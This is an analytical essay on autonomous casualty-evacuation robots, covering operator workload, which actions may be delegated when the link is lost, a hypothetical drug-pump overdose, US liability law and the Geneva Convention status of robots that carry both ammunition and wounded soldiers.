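A perfect connection is no help if the person at the other end is dealing with somebody else. In human-robot research, "fan-out" is the number of machines that one operator can handle:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it again. If each robot runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help five others during those ten minutes. One operator can therefore manage six robots, a number called the fan-out.

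Current Ukrainian practice is at the bottom of this scale. A robot under continuous remote control has a neglect time of practically zero, so its fan-out is one. The actual number of robots per person is even lower, because the 92nd Brigade uses a driver and a navigator for one robot, and MAUL takes three to six people.

Rule (2026) presented *Autonomous CASEVAC and Resupply Using UGVs* on behalf of Applied Research Associates, the American contractor developing the vehicle. He envisages a single operator running ten vehicles in rotation for one company, moving "hundreds of casualties a day" to collection points. The presentation includes no measurements of operator workload.

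A fan-out of ten requires neglect time to be nine times interaction time. If each intervention takes two minutes, every vehicle has to run unaided for 18 minutes between interventions. At 5 kilometres an hour it would cover 1.5 kilometres in that time, which may be the whole trip from a casualty to the collection point. The claim therefore depends on vehicles that can usually finish the journey without help. "In rotation" lowers the requirement a little, since some vehicles will be charging or loading. If only four are moving at once, each needs to run for six minutes between interventions.

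The daily total is harder to believe. At 200 casualties a day, an operator working 24 hours a day would have about seven minutes for each, including any time spent talking to frightened passengers. An infantry company has only roughly 100 to 200 soldiers, so Rule is presumably describing what the vehicles could carry rather than what a company would need.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the vehicles need help at different times. A burst of jamming can stop all ten at once. If the operator then spends two minutes on each, the last one waits 18 minutes. At a hazard of 0.6 per hour, with one passenger per vehicle, these delays would cause 0.85 deaths on average. The last four vehicles would wait 12 minutes or more, past the 10.5-minute break-even point, so their passengers would be better off if the vehicles went on alone.

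A vehicle should start its waiting clock when a request for help goes unanswered, as well as when it loses its signal. Otherwise it could sit in the road with a full-strength connection until an enemy drone arrives.

Doctors can be overloaded in the same way. AMSUS's *Autonomous Patient Transport Unit (APTU)*, a conference summary of the patient cabin in Europe's iMEDCAP project, describes one healthcare provider monitoring several casualties as a way to multiply an army's medical capacity. That provider is also supposed to carry out treatment remotely and give psychological support, but cannot guide a robotic arm towards one patient's chest while comforting another.

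### What "LOC" means

Jänig, the German military doctor who presented iMEDCAP, asked how to handle the ethics of autonomous therapy "in case of LOC" and did not define the abbreviation. To most doctors, LOC means loss of consciousness, or sometimes level of consciousness, but in robotics it could mean loss of communication or connection.

Jänig most likely meant a lost connection, though the evidence doesn't prove it. The patient cabin relies on the remote caregiver that AMSUS describes, so losing that caregiver raises the question he asks, while a patient who faints still has a doctor watching. The other reading, that the patient loses consciousness, also poses a real problem because an unconscious patient cannot consent, and in the worst case both happen at once.

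### What people can authorise in advance

Manzo and Walz, in *Rethinking Casualty Evacuation*, consider unmanned evacuation ethically acceptable when the benefit of quick, safe transport outweighs risks such as enemy interference and the lack of care on the way. They want soldiers and commanders to discuss such evacuations before deployment, partly to avoid "ethical paralysis" in combat. Weighing benefit against risk is a sensible test, but nobody is available to apply it once the link is lost, so people have to apply it beforehand and delegate authority to the machine in advance.

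Whether to grant this authority for an action should depend on how easily the action can be undone, how much harm a delay would cause, and how reliably the machine has performed the action in tests. The table applies these criteria to the evidence as of late 2026. The last column is a proposal, not any army's current rule.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Cost of delay | Evidence of reliability | Authority without a supervisor |
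|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | It can stop again, but a mine is final | High in the open | Demonstrations, mostly with cargo or mannequins | Yes, after a set wait, along the approved route |
| Reroute | As above | High if the road is blocked | Weaker, since the new road is unproven | Yes, but only within areas the planners have cleared |
| Continue a drug | Usually, if it wears off quickly | Stopping suddenly can be dangerous | Pigs, and patients under supervision | Yes, up to a total dose and while the sensors work |
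| Start a drug | Depends on the drug | Minutes to hours | Pigs with lines already in place | Only if a clinician has approved it for this patient |
| Perform a procedure | No | Can be fatal within minutes | Dummies, and organs outside the body | No, until tests on living subjects support it |
| Abandon a pickup | Only if another robot comes in time | May cost the casualty his life | No published tests | Only on fixed grounds, such as a low battery |

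The machine has more freedom to drive than to do anything else, even though a driving mistake can kill, because staying put can also kill and the planners have already looked at the road. Rerouting should be more tightly limited because Ukrainian roads may be mined, and the planners may know nothing about the fields beside those roads.

Continuing a drug is an action and needs its own rule. ReFit's pump once ran for 25 minutes without a blood pressure signal. On a wounded soldier, a pump that loses its sensor should hold the last dose only briefly, then move towards a lower dose that a clinician chose in advance. Losing the supervisor is a separate fault, and the pump can run much longer without a supervisor than without a sensor.

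Before departure, or while the link still works, a clinician can also authorise a new drug for one patient. A useful authorisation would specify the reading that triggers the drug, the largest total dose and an expiry time. A machine can follow an instruction such as "Give up to 500 millilitres of blood if his blood pressure stays below the limit for three minutes, valid for the next hour", and another doctor can check it. Permission to "treat shock as necessary" would leave the software to diagnose the patient.

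Invasive procedures are the hardest case, because the treatment a casualty may need soonest also has the weakest evidence. The earlier example of a needle for a collapsed lung supports acting even on a weak suspicion, but only if the machine can judge the probability and place the needle. No published test shows that iMEDCAP's arm can do both on a moving, living patient. The cautious answer is to withhold permission for the machine to perform these procedures alone, but some casualties will probably die as a result. The restriction should therefore be temporary, and an army that imposes it has a duty to run the tests that could justify lifting it.

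A clinician might grant a narrower permission sooner. If he has already diagnosed the collapsed lung and guided the robotic arm into position when the link fails, the robot has much less left to do than if it had to diagnose the patient from scratch. Even then, the permission should lapse if the vehicle jolts the arm or the patient moves.

Abandoning a pickup belongs on the list because the harm is easy to overlook. The operator sees an intact robot returning with an empty capsule, but the man who was crawling towards it has lost his way out. Waiting is also dangerous, because a robot parked outside a dugout shows drones where people are hiding. The robot should leave only for a reason it can measure reliably, such as a battery level that barely covers the return trip, or at a time the soldiers there already know. It should never leave because it has classified a motionless man as dead.

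The casualty, or the comrades who load him, could also press a button to send the robot off. They cannot see the whole route, but they know whether the casualty is aboard and whether drones are attacking the position.

### Why the safe default for a weapon does not carry over

An armed drone that loses its link before an attack can hold its fire. The target stays alive, and the army may get another chance to attack. Withholding force is usually the safer default for a weapon because a mistaken shot cannot be undone and can kill someone who was previously in no danger.

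Holding fire can also get people killed, because an interceptor that aborts when its link fails can let an attacking drone through. According to Cook, President Zelenskyy told reporters in November 2026 that Ukrainian interceptor drones were losing contact above 160 kilometres an hour, and that Russian jet-powered drones were getting through to electrical substations as a result. But an interceptor's target is another machine, so this is a much easier case for autonomy than an attack on people.

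A rule of "no signal, no action" restrains a weapon by making it hold fire when it loses contact with its supervisor. Applied to an evacuation robot, the same rule is a decision to leave a wounded person at risk, because the casualty was in danger before the robot arrived and is still in danger if it stops.

Some precautions from weapons control suit any machine that can kill someone while unsupervised, including medical robots. A permission should cover a limited area and expire after a limited time. Engineers should test the machine with the link switched off. Commanders should also assume that an operator with ten screens is not watching most of them at any given moment.

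The argument for medical autonomy does not justify autonomous weapons. A machine may drive a casualty onwards without a supervisor's approval because the trip is for his benefit, he may have agreed to it beforehand, and the alternative could well kill him. None of these reasons applies to the person a weapon is aimed at. An army could put the same navigation software in a robot that carries the wounded and one that carries explosives, and Ukraine already uses ground robots for both jobs. A good record of evacuating patients would be evidence that the software can follow a road, but not that the machine can tell whom to attack, and it would not justify letting the machine choose targets.

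## Who is responsible when a medical machine fails, and what does the law protect?

Some machines will injure or kill the people they carry, even with careful limits on what they may do alone. A US soldier harmed this way would normally qualify for military disability benefits but would have little chance of winning damages, or even of learning exactly who was at fault. The laws of war protect him from deliberate attack whether or not the robot carrying him counts as an ambulance.

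### An overdose during link loss

Suppose a soldier with a stomach wound is travelling alone in an unmanned ground vehicle. A remote doctor has approved norepinephrine to keep his average blood pressure at 65 mmHg. The link fails, and two minutes later vibration makes the sensor read 48 when the true pressure is 70. The pump keeps raising the dose. When the link returns, the soldier's pressure is 110, a clot has given way and he is bleeding to death.

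| Who | Possible fault | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ignored a sensor alarm before the link failed, or drove over needlessly rough ground | Alarms on his screen, steering commands, motion data |
| Remote doctor | Set the maximum dose too high, or gave the order no expiry time | The order as entered, and the readings visible at the time |
| Commander | Sent the soldier alone when a medic was available, or used the pump outside its approved conditions | The mission log, with the alternatives and reasons |
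| Manufacturer | Wrote software that trusted an implausible reading, or hid an earlier fault | Raw sensor signal, software version, complaint files |
| Approving authority | Allowed unattended use without testing the pump in a moving vehicle with the link off | Test reports and the conditions of approval |

Several of these faults can be present at once. He might have survived if either the maximum dose had been lower or the software had been better. If both mistakes were necessary for his death, no calculation can neatly divide responsibility between them.

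In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Software cannot be responsible, but the statement leaves out the company that wrote it and the office that approved it. The operator may have had the least power to prevent this overdose. Neither he nor the doctor could do anything once the link failed, so a fair investigator would judge them mainly on what they did before then.

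### What the logs would have to show

If the pump's log contains only the reading of 48 mmHg, the pump will appear to have worked correctly, because raising the dose is the right response to a pressure of 48. Investigators would need the raw sensor signal and a record of the vehicle's movement to see that the reading was false. They would also need every dose change, the rule that triggered it, the software version and the doctor's original order.

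The clocks also have to be synchronized. Suppose the link failed at 21:04 and the pump first raised the dose at 21:06. If the pump's clock is three minutes slow, its log will show the change at 21:03, when the doctor was apparently still watching. That error would shift the blame from the machine to the doctor, who could not have seen the problem.

A drone strike could destroy the log along with the vehicle. The robot could send a short summary whenever the link returns and keep a second copy on the stretcher, where surgeons could also see how much of the drug the patient had received. Both copies need encryption, since a captured log could reveal the route and the unit's position.

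### Who approves the pump

In the United States, a company normally needs the FDA's permission to sell a pump like this. Many ordinary infusion pumps go through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

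The FDA considers a device's intended use as well as its hardware, so a pump that chooses doses for somebody travelling alone would be hard to match to an existing product. If the company tested its pump with a nurse at the bedside, a much safer setting, an approval based on those tests would be little evidence of how the pump performs in a driverless vehicle. US law generally leaves doctors free to use an approved device in ways the approval doesn't cover, so an army doctor might lawfully use the pump there anyway.

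A device can be used before full approval in two main ways. One is a clinical trial under an investigational device exemption, where the consent rules for research apply. The other is an emergency use authorisation, which Congress extended in 2017 to specific, life-threatening risks facing US forces. The FDA must find that the product may be effective, that its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. In 2018 it authorised French freeze-dried plasma for the US military this way. Congress had considered letting the Defense Department authorise such products itself, but left the decision with the FDA.

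However, the FDA does not approve the vehicle's driving, and the Army office that buys the vehicle may know little about the pump. The vehicle and the pump together caused the overdose in the example, so someone has to test the complete system and formally accept responsibility for it.

### What an injured soldier can claim

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over negligence by its employees, but service members mostly cannot use it. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that the government is not liable under the act for injuries to service members that are "incident to service". Lower courts have read that phrase broadly. Reason (2025) describes a serviceman named Beck, who died when a civilian federal employee hit him with a government van. The driver pleaded guilty to criminal negligence, but the courts rejected the widow's claim.

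The Supreme Court refused to hear her appeal, *Beck v. United States*, in November 2025. Justice Thomas criticised the *Feres* precedent and wanted to take the case, while Justice Sotomayor called the precedent difficult to justify but did not vote to hear the appeal (Sotomayor and Thomas, 2025). Earlier that year the Court had turned down *Carter v. United States*, a medical malpractice case whose petition concerned patients who were under no military orders and whose status was changed to active duty only after the malpractice (SCOTUSblog). A soldier given an overdose by a pump during evacuation from battle has a much weaker argument for escaping *Feres* than either of these claimants.

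In December 2019, Congress created a separate route for military malpractice claims that lets service members seek compensation from the Defense Department itself. The statute, reproduced on GovInfo, requires the malpractice to have occurred in a covered military medical facility. The regulation, *Medical Malpractice Claims by Members of the Uniformed Services* (eCFR, 2021), limits these facilities to medical centres, inpatient hospitals, ambulatory care centres and fixed dental clinics. It expressly excludes care in the field, at battalion aid stations, on ships and planes, and in deployed settings, which together include almost everywhere an evacuation robot would go.

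The location of care is less clear when the doctor is remote. If a doctor at a military hospital in Texas sets a dangerous dose for a casualty in a trench, her mistake arguably occurred in a covered facility. The Defense Department could reply that the casualty received the care in the field. Even if the mistake counts as occurring in the hospital, the regulation bars claims arising from combatant activities in time of war, which could well defeat this claim.

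Other limits would protect the machine's designers and the people who wrote its rules. The regulation excludes claims based on product liability or lack of informed consent, and it shields policy decisions about triage. The claimant must show negligence by a human health care provider. If the doctor's order was reasonable and the software was faulty, the claim fails. If both contributed to the harm, the department pays only for the part it attributes to the provider.

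The claimant would also struggle to get the evidence. The process has no discovery, the stage in a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. He can ask for his own medical records, but they will include the pump's log only if the army files it there. If the log goes into a confidential quality assurance review instead, the department can use it to decide his claim without showing it to him. He can appeal to a board of Defense Department lawyers, but no court can review the result.

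A soldier harmed by a pump may still be compensated. The military's general compensation system covers disability and death from nearly any cause during service, and he does not have to prove negligence. This arrangement is defensible because a soldier shot by the enemy and one harmed by a pump may need the same support. But because the benefits don't depend on fault, the system puts no pressure on anyone to find out who or what was at fault.

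The manufacturer could also be sued. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military contractor can defeat a design claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. The way armies now buy robots could weaken that defence. Defence Blog reports that the US Army's 2026 request for an evacuation vehicle listed what the machine must do and used a procedure meant for commercial technology. A company that chose the design itself would find it harder to argue that it was only following the government's specifications.

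### Which rules on military AI apply

The best-known US policy on military autonomy does not cover unarmed medical robots. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so an evacuation robot with a drug pump is exempt on both grounds. If the army mounted a gun on the robot, the directive could apply to the gun's autonomous functions, but it still would not regulate the pump.

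That text may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 directive is the latest available text.

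The memorandum applies more broadly, to AI throughout the national security agencies. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. Software that reads a patient's blood pressure and selects a dose probably meets the broad legal definition of AI that the memorandum uses.

The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do that remotely while the communications link is down. An army could argue that a dose limit and an automatic shut-off are corrective action chosen in advance, which is another reason to make pre-delegated authority specific. But the memorandum gives an injured soldier no right to sue if the army ignores it, and its passage on commanders' accountability covers privacy, free speech and other civil liberties, not injured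 patients.

The Defense Department's 2020 AI principles also cover more than weapons. They make personnel responsible for the AI they develop and use, and require explicitly defined uses, testing, auditable methods and a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These requirements are sensible for a pump, but too general to determine how long it may run without a sensor.

### Ammunition out, a casualty back

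The First Geneva Convention protects vehicles carrying the wounded or medical equipment in the same way as mobile medical units. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds Russia and Ukraine but the United States has not ratified, defines medical transports in more detail. They must be under the control of a party to the conflict and serve only medical purposes. A vehicle can be assigned to this role temporarily, as long as it does only medical work for that entire period.

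Apply this to a robot that takes ammunition to a trench and brings a wounded soldier back:

| Stage | Status of the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Outbound with ammunition | A lawful target, with no right to the emblem |
| At the trench, half unloaded | Still a lawful target |
| Returning with a casualty and leftover ammunition | Not a medical transport, because its use is not exclusively medical |
| Returning with only a casualty, after a formal medical assignment | Arguably a temporary medical transport under the protocol |
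| Next supply run | A lawful target again |

A medical transport normally keeps its protection when it carries a casualty's own rifle, because the convention allows for weapons taken from the wounded. It loses that protection if it carries a crate of grenades. Even a crate of ordinary rations would mean the trip was not exclusively medical, although carrying food is not an attack.

The fourth row is the most difficult. The protocol sets no minimum period, so an army could argue that a single return trip is enough. But a Russian drone pilot who watched the robot deliver shells half an hour earlier has no obvious way to know that its status has changed. The vehicle the US Army wants would make this harder, because its cargo area has to switch quickly between supplies and casualties. A commander who wants legal protection for the robot would do better to reserve some vehicles for medical work,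 though each would then make half its journey empty.

The red cross, red crescent or red crystal makes an ambulance's legal protection visible. An unmarked ambulance is still protected, although the enemy may reasonably fail to recognise it. Putting a red cross on a robot carrying ammunition is unlawful, and using the disguise to kill or wound the enemy can be a war crime. If the robot brings casualties back, a removable panel could in principle display the emblem for the return trip only. But if a crew forgot to take the panel off, the enemy would have reason to distrust the next robot that displayed the emblem.

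A medical robot's cameras can also put its legal protection at risk. A medical vehicle loses that protection if its side uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, normally after a warning has been ignored. Filming the road to steer is not such an act, but feeding enemy positions from the same camera into a targeting map probably is. The robot's video should therefore go to its crew and stay out of the wider intelligence network.

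### Does a medical vehicle need a medic aboard?

The treaties do not mention uncrewed medical vehicles, so they can be read in two ways. On the permissive reading, a vehicle qualifies for protection through its purpose and use, whether or not it has a crew. NATO's research group on casualty evacuation by unmanned aircraft considered such flights legally permissible. On the stricter reading, some of the rules depend on having people aboard who can hear a warning, submit to an inspection and look after the patient, so a machine that can do none of this does not qualify, even when it is carrying a wounded person.

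The permissive reading is stronger for ground vehicles, because the definition doesn't require a crew, and a speaker and a remote operator can address most of the practical concerns. The operator's status is a separate matter, because someone who moves ammunition in the morning and casualties at night doesn't work exclusively in medicine and so doesn't gain a medic's protection while moving casualties.

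Aircraft face tighter restrictions. The First Convention protects medical aircraft only while they fly at heights and times and on routes that both sides have agreed, and it requires them to obey an order to land. Under the 1977 protocol, they need no agreement to fly over land that friendly forces clearly control. Near the front, an aircraft without an agreement flies at its own risk, though the enemy must respect it after recognising it as medical. The protocol also bans medical aircraft from carrying equipment intended for gathering intelligence.

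The hexacopter that carried a wounded soldier in October 2026 would have trouble meeting these conditions. It was designed as a bomber and presumably looked like one from below. An army could disarm it and assign it to medical work for one flight, but an enemy soldier with a rifle would have only seconds to guess that. A drone that has lost its link also cannot respond to an order to land unless it has another way to receive one.

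### The person inside

A wounded soldier who has stopped fighting is protected in his own right. Deliberately killing him is a war crime even if he is lying on ammunition boxes. Whether a particular Russian attack on an evacuation robot, like those Euromaidan Press reported, was a crime depends partly on what the attacker knew, and an unmarked, closed capsule looks much the same with or without a casualty inside.

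Now suppose the drone pilot can see a casualty on an open cart that also holds shells, and he wants to destroy the shells. The vehicle is a lawful target, but the casualty is not. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule on proportionality protects him. The rule forbids attacks whose expected incidental harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it refers only to civilians. The ICRC argues in its 2016 commentary on the First Convention that attackers must count wounded soldiers too. On a narrower reading, the rule covers only civilians, and a soldier near a military target shares its risks.

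The ICRC's view makes more sense, since it would be odd to forbid shooting a helpless man but give his life no weight when bombing the cart carrying him. He might still be killed under that view, because an attacker could decide that destroying the shells justified his death. His own side can protect him more reliably by unloading the ammunition before putting him on the cart.

### Reporting failures and near misses

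Current US law does very little to guarantee that anyone learns from a failure in the field. The Defense Department must report malpractice findings and payments to the Defense Health Agency within 30 days, but only when they come through the claims process, which excludes nearly all care at the front. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, but this helps only if the unit tells the manufacturer about the failure.

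A Senate committee has proposed a better approach, described in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Its draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require weapons to have fail-safes and keep records of how they selected targets. The repository should cover an unarmed pump, but whether it would depends on the final definitions. The draft is part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Liang notes that the House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

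Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than deaths and usually leave someone who can describe what happened. After ReFit's pump lost its pressure signal, the team published the incident and revised the software, even though the pig had survived. In a war, the same event might go unreported because the patient lived and the crew had another mission to run. The Ukrainian battalion that fetched two men in November 2025 had someone in the control room recording mistakes, which other units could do with little effort. People will report more if an honest report does not automatically lead to punishment. Recklessness and concealment can be handled in separate proceedings.

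The reports also need to count uses without incident, because a pump's overdose rate can't be estimated from overdoses alone. One overdose in 30 uses is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%, while one in 300 suggests a rate below 2%.

This matters when deciding whether to ground a fleet, meaning to stop using every machine of one type. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 out of 100 unattended casualties die without the pump. With it, 18 die of their wounds and some others die of overdoses. The pump is worth keeping if it kills fewer than 12. If it kills two, grounding the fleet would result in ten more deaths, but if it kills 15, keeping it in service would result in three more. One overdose death in 30 uses is consistent with either rate.

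A partial restriction would often be the best first response. The army could switch off unattended dosing but let medics keep using the pump, or cut the maximum dose until engineers find the fault. A medic should be able to take a suspect pump out of use at once. A named medical safety officer should have the power to withdraw the whole fleet from use. That officer should not answer to the programme that bought the pumps, because the programme has a reason to keep them running.

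A manufacturer that discovers a lethal fault may not be able to fix it alone. The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off their equipment during a war, but it also means that an official must approve the fix, so the army should keep someone with that authority on call at all hours. The army could also borrow a rule from Directive 3000.09, which requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially, and retest a repaired pump in a moving vehicle with the link switched off before using it on another casualty.
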